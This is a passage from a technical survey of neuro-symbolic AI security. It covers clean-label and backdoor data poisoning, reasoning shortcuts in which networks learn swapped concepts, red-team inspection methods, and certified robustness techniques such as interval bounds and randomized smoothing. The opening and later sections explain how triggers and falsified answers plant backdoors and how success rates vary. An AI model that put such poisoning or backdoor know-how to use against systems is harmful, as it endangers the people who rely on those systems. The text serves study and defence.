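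*How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning* (Chiru, 2025) compared attacks that changed only the images with attacks that also changed the answers. When the task was to find the remainder after dividing one digit by another, changing only the images succeeded at most about 15 per cent of the time, and changing the answers as well raised this to about 75 per cent. On addition, success stayed near 10 per cent either way. Guranda's much higher rates on addition with the same kind of system show how much the result depends on the trigger and the choice of false answers.

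### Beyond one image and one framework

The tests by Corallo and colleagues covered one neuro-symbolic framework and only one image at a time, but many systems combine several images. An attacker who can mark both digits in an addition task leaves no clean context and can reach every sum from 0 to 18. If the attacker can mark only one, the other digit serves as c.

The tests also left out attackers who can falsify concept labels. *CAT* (2024) describes a backdoor planted through these labels in concept bottleneck models. It reports that the backdoor is difficult to activate because, during use, the attacker can supply only an image and cannot set the concepts directly. An attacker who also altered the training images might avoid this difficulty, and would no longer have to imply the false concept through the answers.

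Corallo and colleagues suggest adding trusted context to tasks that have none, so that fewer outputs are reachable. In the driving task, for example, a traffic light could send the car a signed radio message with its current colour, and a rule could forbid driving forward on red whatever the camera shows. "Forward" would then be unreachable at a red light, even for an attacker who could read the message. The car would still be vulnerable to a backdoor that hides an obstacle at a green light, since the message contains only the light's colour.

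## Whether the network learned the concepts the rules assume

Target reachability limits which answers a false symbol can lead to, whatever the symbols mean. But a rule such as "stop if there is a pedestrian" protects people only if the network's "pedestrian" output responds to pedestrians. Training may not ensure this, because designers usually supply only the final answers, and the network learns the concepts without direct supervision.

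### Right answers from wrong concepts

Suppose a car stops if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise drives on. Its network has swapped the two concepts.

| In the picture | Network's output | Car's command | Correct command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Drive | Drive |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

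Every command is correct, so more training pictures would not reveal the mistake. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. An ambulance using this network would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

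They define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true concepts. To count shortcuts, they assume that each picture shows its concepts unambiguously and that each combination of concepts has one correct answer. Let g be the true combination, α(g) the combination the network outputs, and β the program that derives the answer. The mapping α is a shortcut if

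β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for some g.

The number of shortcuts is therefore

Σ_α Π_g 1[β(α(g)) = β(g)] − 1

The sum covers every mapping the network could learn, the product covers every combination in the training data, and subtracting 1 removes the intended mapping. In the car example, three combinations lead to "stop", and the network can map each one to any of the three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. This count includes only mappings that always give the same output for the same concepts. The network could also learn a mixture of several shortcuts.

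### What rules shortcuts out

The simplest protection against shortcuts is a program in which only one combination of concepts leads to each answer, such as a program that adds a known number to a digit. Once every digit has appeared in the data, no shortcut can fit it. By contrast, in the driving task of Corallo and colleagues, about two million combinations of concepts lead to at most 16 answers.

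The training data also affect whether a network learns the right concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a system that learns from only two sums of handwritten digits, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The first new sum determines the value of the 5, which then determines the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2.

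More data can't help if the rule is ambiguous. Suppose the answer is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are the same. A network that processes both bits together has 15 shortcuts even if it is trained on every combination. If it processes each bit separately, only one shortcut remains, which swaps 0 and 1. Changing the rule to add the bits removes that shortcut too, since 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums.

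In 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on sums of two digits, with every pair of digits in the training data. They kept 30 networks of each kind that fitted the answers almost perfectly. Shortcuts affected 96.7 per cent of the DeepProbLog networks, 82.9 per cent of those trained with semantic loss and all the Logic Tensor Networks. When the networks instead read each digit separately, none had a shortcut. Separate reading is harder to arrange for driving, where the traffic light and the pedestrian appear in the same picture.

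It also wasn't enough when the data left out most combinations. The table shows DeepProbLog's results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed and false detections. The even-and-odd task used only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, and no pair mixed even and odd. A network could therefore read a 4 as a 5 and an 8 as a 7 and still get the correct sum, 12. The next task used only three pairs of digits.

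| Task | Training | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd sums | Answers only | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd sums | With concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd sums | With concept labels and two other penalties | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Three pairs of digits | Sums only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Three pairs of digits | Products only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Three pairs of digits | Sums and products | 100.0 | 99.8 |
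| Driving | Answers only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving | With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Of the two other penalties, one made the network reconstruct the image from its concepts and the other encouraged it to use all the digits. Learning sums and products together worked best because few false readings give the right answer to both. On the driving task, concept labels improved the concepts but slightly lowered the score for the answers, so a developer who chose the system with the best answers would have ended up with worse concepts.

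A theorem in the overview by Marconato and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee. If the formula above gives a count of zero shortcuts, a DeepProbLog system that fits the answers perfectly, with unlimited data, must have learned the right concepts. Real systems don't fit perfectly, but for a network that reads k objects separately, a related theorem limits the concept error rate to roughly the k-th root of the answer error rate, up to a constant. If 1 per cent of the answers are wrong, the limit, ignoring the constant, is about 10 per cent for two objects and 40 per cent for five.

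### Counting shortcuts before training

Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench in 2024, a collection of tasks for studying shortcuts. Its counting tool, countrss, needs only the rules and a list of the combinations in the training data, so designers can use it before training. It represents a mapping as a grid of 0s and 1s, in which each 1 links a true concept to a learned one. It then writes the conditions for a shortcut as a logical formula and estimates how many grids satisfy it. The estimate assumes the network reads each concept separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large. A network that mixes concepts could therefore have shortcuts the tool does not count.

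The suite also measures collapse, which happens when a network gives several true concepts the same output. Collapse is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of true concepts and p is the number of different outputs the network uses. A network that reads ten digits as only six has a collapse of 0.4. One that swaps 0 and 1 has a collapse of 0, so the measure doesn't detect shortcuts that only swap concepts.

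Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, check whether the rules leave exactly one possible mapping. In their example, four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The system knows only that the outer two add up to 3 and so do the inner two. If each digit appears once, eight mappings fit. Labelling one inner image as a 1 also settles the other inner image and leaves two mappings, and one more label on an outer image leaves only the right one. (The paper gives four mappings after the first label, which would be correct if two images could share a digit.)

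Their repair method adds constraints, each ruling out at least one wrong mapping, until none remain. They also prove that checking only for swaps of two concepts is not enough, because three or more concepts can change places in a cycle. No known method can always decide quickly whether a task is free of shortcuts, so the check may be impractical for large rule sets.

### Repairs and warnings

Concept labels are the most direct fix, but they are expensive, and a powerful network could learn the labelled combinations correctly and still misclassify the others. A cheaper method from 2025 uses a few labelled examples of each concept and makes the network classify new images by their similarity to those examples. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, this removed the shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes but not in the driving task, where full concept labels also failed.

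Other methods leave the shortcuts in place and warn the user about them. One method trains several networks to give the right answers using concepts that differ as much as possible. In the car, one network might classify a pedestrian as a red light while another classifies it correctly. Their disagreement shows that the training answers are not enough to distinguish these two concepts. Five to ten networks were enough in the tests. A person can then label the concepts on which the networks disagree most.

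A single network's confidence doesn't reliably show whether it has learned the wrong concepts. Suppose a system checks whether two bits differ. The bits are 1 and 0, but the system can't tell which symbol is which. It should give probability 0.5 to 1-0 and 0.5 to 0-1, since both lead to the right answer. If it treats the bits as independent, it can represent this uncertainty only by giving each bit a 0.5 probability of being 1. That also gives 1-1 and 0-0 a probability of 0.25 each, so half the probability goes to the wrong answer. Training therefore pushes the network toward high confidence in one reading, which may be wrong. NeSyDM, a 2026 method, avoids this problem by filling in the concepts one after another, so that each can depend on the others.

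### Scallop against matched networks

A shortcut might also make a system easier to attack. Richards and colleagues found a possible case in their February 2025 comparison of Scallop systems with plain networks. Both systems in each pair used the same basic image or sound network, but the Scallop version used a symbolic program in place of learned reasoning.

There were six kinds of task. In two of them, the system was given two, three or five handwritten digits and either added them up or counted the 3s and 4s. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the program used 11 concepts, such as "has wheels", to choose the class. For leaves, the program used shape, edge and texture to choose one of 11 species. In the speech task, the system had to recognise 13 short words from their individual sounds. In Pathfinder, it had to decide whether a path connected two dots.

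The table shows percentages for Scallop with k = 3. Attack success is the share of normal accuracy that the attack removed, and the last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Task | Normal accuracy, network | Normal accuracy, Scallop | Attack success, network | Attack success, Scallop | Accuracy under attack, network | Accuracy under attack, Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4 | 98.6 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
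| Sum of three digits | 97.5 | 97.8 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 79.9 | 91.3 |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3 | 96.3 | 99.1 | 10.4 | 0.3 | 86.3 |
| 3s and 4s in two digits | 99.4 | 99.3 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 94.0 | 96.1 |
| 3s and 4s in three digits | 98.8 | 98.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 88.9 | 94.3 |
| 3s and 4s in five digits | 97.5 | 98.1 | 31.4 | 9.0 | 66.9 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 | 71.3 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Leaves | 86.3 | 81.8 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 34.5 | 24.1 |
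| Speech | 86.2 | 84.8 | 66.4 | 86.9 | 29.0 | 11.1 |
| Pathfinder | 72.6 | 73.4 | 71.3 | 99.0 | 20.8 | 0.7 |

The result for sums of five digits is the most dramatic but the least useful for judging robustness, because the plain network had not learned the task and the attack had little accuracy to remove. Counting 3s and 4s among five digits is a fairer test because the plain network and Scallop were both about 98 per cent accurate without an attack. On that task, the attack removed 31.4 per cent of the plain network's accuracy and 9.0 per cent of Scallop's.

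Scallop's results on sums are consistent with the attack ruining each digit independently with the same probability, q. All n digits then stay intact with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and the success rates for two, three and five digits all imply a q of a little over 2 per cent. The program seems to have passed on the network's errors without adding any. The same calculation for the plain network gives 4 per cent per digit for two digits and 6 per cent for three, so its learned arithmetic apparently added another weakness. The rules helped by replacing that arithmetic, and there is no sign that they corrected misread digits.

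The other tasks had no arithmetic to replace. On CIFAR-10, the plain network and the four Scallop versions all failed almost completely under attack. Richards and colleagues write that the plain network was more accurate, but in their figures it scored 2.2 per cent and the Scallop versions scored 1.9 to 4.1 per cent. The choice of concepts may have allowed little protection. A dog and a horse differ only in "has hooves", and a dog and a cat only in "has retractable claws", so one wrongly predicted concept can be enough to change the class.

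On leaves and speech, Scallop was more vulnerable than the plain network at every value of k. Lower normal accuracy does not explain this. Without an attack, Scallop's speech system with k = 15 was more accurate than the plain network, at 87.7 per cent, but the attack removed 84.9 per cent of that accuracy. The two speech systems were trained with different loss functions, so the rules may not be the only cause. The main results include no measure of variation between training runs, so small differences are hard to interpret.

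### Do shortcuts make a system easier to attack?

For Pathfinder, Richards and colleagues plotted the network's concepts over the pictures. The network was supposed to mark the dots and the connections between neighbouring pixels. Instead, it marked nearly the same circuit in the same place on every picture and changed the answer by switching a single dot on or off. The program traced the path correctly, but that path had nothing to do with the picture.

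They observed that this shortcut was associated with greater vulnerability. A single switch might be easy to attack. But even in a system that had learned the right concepts, one false concept could change the answer by breaking a real path. The attack also ran for only ten steps. A clear switch may have given the search an easy direction to follow, and a longer search might have harmed the plain network just as much.

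The other tasks do not show a consistent link. A system that counts 3s and 4s together can read every 3 as a 4 and still get the count right, and it can confuse the other eight digits with one another. If the network has one output for each digit, about 67 million mappings (2² × 8⁸) give the right count for every picture. Shortcuts were therefore very easy to learn in this task. Scallop still resisted the attack better than the plain network, but nobody measured whether it had learned a shortcut.

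Some shortcuts cannot affect robustness as long as the program stays the same. Suppose two networks are identical except that one swaps the outputs for 3 and 4. The program treats both digits the same way, so the two systems give the same answer for every picture, including attacked ones. Wrong names alone therefore can't explain a difference in robustness, but a shortcut could affect robustness if it changes which features the network uses or how many differences it has to learn.

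An experiment could test this with the same counting task. One group of networks would learn the ten digits from correct labels. Another would learn from labels that mark every 3 or 4 as "3" and every other digit as "0". Both groups would have the same pictures, number of labels and program, and both could be perfectly accurate at the task. If the group with collapsed concepts lost more accuracy under the strongest attack the tester could design for each network, the shortcut would be the likely cause.

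Pathfinder needs a similar test because its shortcut is different. Its pictures are artificial, so a researcher could label the true dots and connections. One group of networks would train on these labels. Because extra labels might make any network more robust, a control group would train on labels that describe the fixed circuit and its switch. The researcher would train each group several times, compare them at equal accuracy on normal pictures, and let the attacks search for much longer than ten steps. If only the true labels reduced the success of attacks, that would be good evidence that the shortcut caused the weakness. If both sets of labels did, the extra training would be the better explanation.

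### Do backdoors create shortcuts?

An attacker uses a backdoor to make the network assign false concepts to some pictures. Langeveld tried to measure whether a backdoor also increases the risk of shortcuts in DeepProbLog, using one task that adds two digits and another that decides whether a single digit is odd or even. The measure was a theoretical upper limit on shortcut risk, and a higher limit means that worse concepts are possible.

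| System | Odd or even: accuracy | Odd or even: risk limit | Addition: accuracy | Addition: risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, basic settings | 77% | 1.2214 | 77% | 4.641 |
| Clean, tuned | 100% | 1.2718 | 99% | 5.6085 |
| Backdoor, basic settings | 78% | 1.2681 | 70% | 5.6108 |
| Backdoor, tuned | 96% | 1.2792 | 92% | 5.6074 |

The accuracy figures are for pictures without the trigger. Langeveld concludes that backdoors generally increase shortcut risk and that the measure could help detect them, but the figures do not support this well. On addition, the tuned system had a slightly lower limit with a backdoor than without one, and tuning a clean system raised the limit far more than adding a backdoor to a tuned one did.

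Langeveld's calculation also uses the wrong value for ε, which in the formula is the highest probability that the network may give to a wrong concept. A good network should have a low ε, but Langeveld used the system's accuracy, which makes a more accurate network look riskier. This may explain the surprising finding that tuning increased the risk.

In any case, an upper limit would not show which concepts the network had learned. In the odd-or-even task, even a clean system could read every 3 as a 7 and still answer correctly every time, because both are odd. A direct test would compare how clean and backdoored networks read the digits, with and without the trigger. The context-by-context results of Corallo and colleagues are better evidence that a backdoor changes concepts.

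### Inspecting the concepts

A red team can make this comparison because a neuro-symbolic system has a named output for each concept. A plain network that outputs only "stop" or "drive" has no concept outputs to check. A tester could train a second model to detect "pedestrian" in the network's internal activations, but detecting it would not show that the network uses the concept to decide.

The basic test is to tabulate the network's output for each true concept in a set of labelled pictures. If the red team checks 300 random pictures of pedestrians and finds no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate on such pictures is below 1 per cent. The set must also include pictures in which concepts that usually occur together appear separately. If every pedestrian in the set is standing at a red light, the table can't show whether the network has confused pedestrians with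 red lights.

Editing pictures is a more specific test. When a red team removes a pedestrian, the probability of "pedestrian" should fall and that of "red light" should stay about the same. In the car with swapped concepts, the probability of "red light" would fall instead, and that of "pedestrian" would stay about the same. The team can also connect the network to another program, such as the ambulance's rules, that gives different commands for the two concepts. If the network was trained with a penalty, the team also has to check that the final answer depends on the concepts.

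Inspection can also explain individual mistakes. Ly, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence*, a laboratory report from November, used ISED to train systems that identify aircraft from their attributes in overhead images. These systems were slightly less accurate than plain networks (89.7 against 92.1 per cent on one dataset and 91.1 against 92.5 on another), but the researchers could trace a wrong answer to the attribute that the network had misclassified. If a system had mistaken a four-engine plane for a two-engine one, for example, the developers would know what kind of training picture to add.

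This kind of tracing works only if the attributes have their intended meanings. In the car with swapped concepts, an engineer might spend weeks improving traffic-light detection when the network had reacted to something that looked like a pedestrian. Ly and colleagues also built a tool that takes a description in ordinary language and generates the system's design and the table of attributes for each class. Such a table needs a check for ambiguity before training, since people may not have considered whether it determines what each attribute means.

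Clean test pictures are not enough to find a backdoor. If the red team can examine the training data, it can look for pictures whose answers conflict with their visible concepts, such as a picture of a 5 that is paired with a known 8 but has the answer 14. It can then add any feature those pictures share, such as a patch in one corner, to a clean picture and test whether the concepts the network identifies change.

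## What proofs of robustness can and cannot replace

Inspections and attacks can reveal faults, but a failed attack doesn't show that there are none. A better attack may succeed later, as happened with all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a cat-and-mouse game that certified defences are meant to end. A robustness certificate is a proof or statistical guarantee that no change within a stated bound alters the output.

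The usual reply is that a proof covers only the specified property, set of changes and version of the system. Chiatti and colleagues add that guarantees for neural networks often rest on simplified assumptions or need a lot of computation, though they expect symbolic methods to remain essential for assurance.

### Limits on the concepts

A tester can try only some of the altered images that an attacker could make, but a verifier covers all of them at once by replacing each pixel's value with a range. If a pixel has the value 0.50 and the attacker can change it by up to 0.01, its range is 0.49 to 0.51. Interval bound propagation then works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range that must contain each neuron's output. If a neuron computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.6 − 3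 × 0.1 = 0.9. The ranges from the last layer are limits on the probabilities of the concepts.

These ranges contain every possible output, but they are often too wide. Suppose two neurons both output a, whose range is 0.2 wide, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as unrelated and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls this the dependency problem. Other methods reduce it by carrying formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes a version that works back from the output to find two linear functions of the inputs that bound the true output from above and below. According to *TorchLean* (2026), such methods typically give much tighter bounds.

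### Passing the limits through the rules

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas et al., 2025) extended these methods to systems that reason with probabilities. Its method compiles the rules into an arithmetic circuit, which contains only addition, subtraction and multiplication, and attaches the circuit to the network's outputs. The whole system then becomes one calculation from the pixels to the answer, and an existing verifier for neural networks, auto_LiRPA, can pass the pixel ranges through that calculation.

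A small example shows what happens in the circuit. A car stops if there is a red light or an obstacle. Suppose the verifier has proved that, whatever the attacker does within the limit, the network gives the red light a probability R between 0.4 and 0.8 and the obstacle a probability O between 0.2 and 0.4. The circuit adds the probability of a red light to the probability of an obstacle without a red light:

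P(stop) = R + (1 − R) × O

The range of 1 − R is 0.2 to 0.6. Multiplying it by the range of O gives 0.04 to 0.24, and adding R gives 0.44 to 1.04. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit is too high. The lower limit is below 0.5, so the verifier can't prove that the car will stop.

In this case it is easy to find the true limits. With one concept fixed, the formula is a straight line in the other, so its extremes must lie at the ends of the ranges. That leaves four corners to check:

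| Red light | Obstacle | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 |

The true range is 0.52 to 0.88, so the car always stops. The interval method could not prove this because R appears twice in the formula, and the method calculated the lower limit using 0.4 for one R and 0.8 for the other. If the same rule is written as 1 − (1 − R)(1 − O), each concept appears only once, and interval arithmetic gives exactly 0.52 to 0.88. The way the compiler writes the circuit therefore partly determines what a verifier can prove.

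Even the four corners may be too pessimistic, because lowering R to 0.4 and lowering O to 0.2 might require opposite changes to the same pixels. No single image would then reach that corner.

The number of corners doubles with each added concept, so n concepts have 2ⁿ corners. Manginas and colleagues prove that finding the exact limits, starting from the rules, is NP^#P-hard. In the worst case, the task combines two hard problems, which are searching through the corners and, at each corner, adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts that satisfy the rules. The driving task of Corallo and colleagues has 21 concepts, which give about two million corners and up to two million combinations at each, for a total of up to about four trillion terms. Compiling the rules does the hard part of the adding once, in advance. The search through the corners remains, but the interval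 method avoids it by accepting looser limits.

### Proofs for digits and driving

Manginas and colleagues tested the method on sums of two to six handwritten digits, using a network that read 98 per cent of single digits correctly. They compared it with a hybrid method that used intervals for the network but used a solver to find exact limits through the rules. The table shows the percentage of test sums that each method proved robust when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.001.

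| Digits added | Exact limits through the rules | Intervals throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60 | 90.60 |
| 3 | 86.17 | 86.11 |
| 4 | 81.33 | 81.21 |
| 5 | 78.31 | 76.67 |

The looser method lost very little and was far faster. With changes of 0.01 and five or six digits, the hybrid did not finish a single sum in 72 hours, although its solver could use up to 1,024 threads and the interval method used one. Marabou, an exact solver for neural networks, averaged 314 seconds to check the network on one digit, without any rules.

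If the network's errors are independent, about 96 per cent of two-digit sums and 90 per cent of five-digit sums should be right without an attack. The interval method therefore left about 5 per cent of the two-digit sums and 14 per cent of the five-digit sums undecided. An attack might be able to change those answers, or the method's limits might be too loose to prove that no attack can.

The driving test used dashcam images of 240 by 320 pixels. One network detected red lights and cars in front, and another chose whether to brake or accelerate. One rule required the car to brake for a red light or a car in front, and the other required it to either brake or accelerate, but not both. An image counted as robust if the probability that both rules held stayed above 0.5.

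| Largest change per pixel | Images proved robust (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82 | 0.091 |
| 0.00005 | 92.68 | 0.092 |
| 0.0001 | 82.64 | 0.091 |
| 0.0005 | 6.21 | 0.092 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.092 |

The speed is impressive, but the proofs cover only tiny changes. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the networks used that scale, even the largest change in the table is too small to save in such a file. The PGD attacks by Richards and colleagues on handwritten digits allowed changes of 0.03. Manginas and colleagues expect that tighter methods and networks trained to be easy to verify will allow proofs for larger changes.

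The property is also weaker than it seems, because it only requires the two networks to agree with each other, even if they are wrong about the road. Suppose an attacker hides a red light, so that the detector gives it a probability of 0.02, and also makes the second network accelerate with probability 0.98. If the detector also gives a car in front a probability of 0.02, the rules hold with probability 0.96, so the certified property still holds while the car drives through the red light.

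### Certificates based on random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify larger changes. The system classifies thousands of copies of an image, each with different random noise, and outputs the most common answer. A small change to the image barely affects the overall mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. No change shorter than R can alter the answer, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

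σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the share of copies with the most common answer, and p_B is the share with the next most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values. Changing every colour value in a 32-by-32 image by 1/255 gives a length of 0.22. The guarantee is statistical because the shares are estimated from a sample. The studies below that report certified accuracy use a confidence level of 99.9 per cent.

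Yang and colleagues used smoothing to certify a system much like the Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline, in which weighted rules combine the outputs of several detectors. Smoothing limits how far a small change to the input can move each detector's probability. For example, with σ = 0.5 and a change of length 0.25, a probability of 0.90 must stay between 0.78 and 0.96. A second calculation uses these ranges to limit the probability of the system's final answer. In the paper's illustration, the stop-sign detector's guaranteed probability is only 0.3, but those for the octagon and the word "STOP" are each at least 0.9. Combining them through the rules raises the guaranteed probability of a stop sign to 0.7.

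Yang and colleagues prove that checking the robustness of such rules is at least as hard as the counting the rules require, so their algorithm relies on another program for the counting. The final probability is a ratio of two sums, and the algorithm bounds the numerator and denominator separately. This treats the attacker as able to choose different detector outputs for each sum, which overestimates the attacker's power, so the algorithm adds adjustable terms that reduce the overestimate.

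The experiment used 12 types of road sign and 25 detectors. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the system classifies correctly and for which the method proves that no allowed change alters the answer. The table gives each system's best result across three noise levels.

| Length of change | Network alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
| 0.25 | 88.4 | 91.0 |
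| 0.50 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| 1.00 | 61.7 | 62.5 |

The rules always helped, but they helped less as the changes grew. Yang and colleagues emphasise a larger gap that appears when the noise is weak. With σ = 0.12 and changes of 0.50, certified accuracy was 0 per cent for the network alone and 73.2 per cent for the system with rules. This gap matters if a defender has underestimated the attacker. A defender who expected changes of that size could use stronger noise, and the network alone would then also reach 73.2 per cent.

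On financial news, the gain was larger, from 38.4 to 58.8 per cent in the hardest test. But there was no good method for certifying the text detectors, so Yang and colleagues assumed a limit on how far an attacker could change the detectors' outputs. The result therefore certifies only the system's rules.

### More rules and larger images

Exact counting becomes too slow with many rules. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a second neural network that approximates the effect of the rules, then smoothed the whole system. This guarantees that no change shorter than R alters the final answer. For photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the system combined 163 predictions using 1,590 rules, such as "a raccoon is furry".

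The table compares certified accuracy with the best neural baseline. For PDF files, the attacker could alter any seven of 3,514 yes-or-no features.

| Task | Size of change | Best neural baseline | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.0 | 36.0 | 61.8 |
| Five-letter words | 0.5 | 24.8 | 73.6 |
| Road signs | 0.4 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 features | 53.8 | 54.5 |

The paper's summary gives a much larger gain for PDF files, from 22.6 per cent with an ensemble of networks to 54.5 per cent. A single network that also learned to predict the features used in the rules reached 53.8 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came without explicit rules.

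This explanation does not work for the animals, because the network that also learned the attributes reached only 34.0 per cent. CARE's certified accuracy depended heavily on the number of attribute detectors. With ten randomly chosen detectors and their rules, it was 29.2 per cent, below the best baseline. It rose to 40.8 per cent with 30 detectors and 57.8 per cent with 70.

### Guaranteeing a set of answers

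*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) certifies a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It builds on conformal prediction, which measures how poorly the right answer fits each labelled calibration image, then chooses a cut-off that would have kept the right answer for about 90 per cent of those images. If new images come from the same source, the answers kept by that cut-off include the right one at least 90 per cent of the time on average.

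An attack breaks this guarantee because attacked images do not resemble the calibration images. COLEP restores it by calculating the worst score that an attacker could cause on each calibration image. It again uses smoothing for the detectors and a formula to pass the limits through the rules. The designer can instead keep the ordinary cut-off and calculate the lowest level to which the 90 per cent could fall, which Kang and colleagues call the certified coverage. They report improvements in certified coverage over an earlier method that used smoothing but no rules, of up to 12 per cent on road signs, 9 per cent on CIFAR-10 photographs and 14 per cent on animals.

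They also ran an adaptive PGD attack on the complete system, with changes of length 0.25. The system's coverage stayed above 90 per cent, while that of ordinary conformal prediction fell below it. Coverage is a weaker guarantee than certified accuracy, though. A set that lists every road sign always contains the right one but doesn't help a car choose what to do. Coverage is also an average, so if 5 per cent of images show stop signs, a system could miss all of them and still have 95 per cent coverage.

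### Using proofs and attacks together

A proof and an attack give opposite limits on the same quantity. True robust accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the bound. Every image with a valid certificate for the right answer belongs to this share, and no image that an attack has fooled does. So

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

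The results for CARE show how wide this range can be. The middle columns give CARE's results with the strongest noise. The last column gives the highest accuracy under attack that any neural baseline reached at any noise strength.

| Task and length of change | CARE, certified | CARE, under attack | Best baseline, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 1.8 | 65.8 | 76.8 | 48.4 |
| Animals, 2.4 | 56.0 | 73.4 | 38.6 |
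| Words, 0.4 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 30.0 |
| Words, 0.8 | 44.0 | 72.6 | 14.4 |
| Words, 1.2 | 18.0 | 63.2 | 4.4 |

CARE's true robust accuracy on the test images is between 65.8 and 76.8 per cent for animals with changes of size 1.8, and between 18.0 and 63.2 per cent for words with changes of size 1.2. The upper figures are probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues designed this attack against the main network and then tested the altered images on the whole system. An attack that also targeted the other detectors and the rules might lower them.

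In every row, CARE's certified accuracy is higher than the best baseline's accuracy under attack. This is much stronger evidence than comparing both systems' accuracy under attack, because no better attack of the same size could reverse the order on these images. CARE also had many more networks, so the result doesn't show that the rules were responsible. On road signs, the ranges of possible accuracy overlap. With changes of 0.6, CARE's best certified accuracy was 75.3 per cent, while one baseline kept 78.0 per cent under attack.

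Manginas and colleagues ran no attacks, so their driving results give only a lower limit on robustness. With changes of 0.001, that limit is 0, so the system might be nearly always safe, or an attacker might always be able to fool it.

A red team can use certificates to decide where to search. The undecided images deserve the most effort, while certified images need only a few attacks within the certified bound, as a check on the verifier. If such an attack changes a certified answer, the cause may be a bug or a difference between the system the verifier analysed and the one in use. With a statistical certificate, it could also be the small chance of error that the confidence level allows.

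### Newer kinds of certificate

Since 2025, researchers have extended robustness certificates in several ways. Chen and Zhao's theorem holds for each image as well as on average, so one could combine it with a verifier for the attribute networks to prove a limit on how far an attacker can change the final answer.

*BehaVerify* (2026) covers behaviour trees, which are programs that robots and game characters use to choose their next action. Some steps in the tree may use a neural network. The tool can run the network on every possible combination of inputs and store the outputs in a table, and a model checker then examines the complete program. This avoids loose limits, but it works only for a small number of inputs with whole-number values. Three inputs with ten values each need 1,000 rows, while a 28-by-28 image with 256 shades of grey would need 256⁷⁸⁴ rows.

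Other work certifies the evidence instead of the image. *Minimum-Cost Robust Evidence Certificates for Horn Reasoning under Correlated Source Failures* (2026) presents a method for finding the minimum-cost set of records from which a conclusion still follows after some sources fail. Suppose it takes any two of three reports to prove that a device is infected. The conclusion survives the loss of any one report, but if two of the reports come from the same source, losing that source leaves only one. The method treats the rules and trusted facts as fixed and considers the loss of records, so it would not protect against the false facts that ROAR adds to a knowledge graph.

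### What a certificate leaves open

The rules may be wrong. If the designers of the car leave pedestrians out of the rules, a verifier can prove that the car always brakes for red lights and other cars, even though it will drive towards a pedestrian. Like a proof checker, a verifier cannot check whether a specification includes everything that matters.

The concepts may not have their intended meanings either. The network that swaps "red light" and "pedestrian" gives the right command for every picture, so its commands can be certified. To detect the swap, a verifier would need labels for the concepts and a property that mentions them separately.

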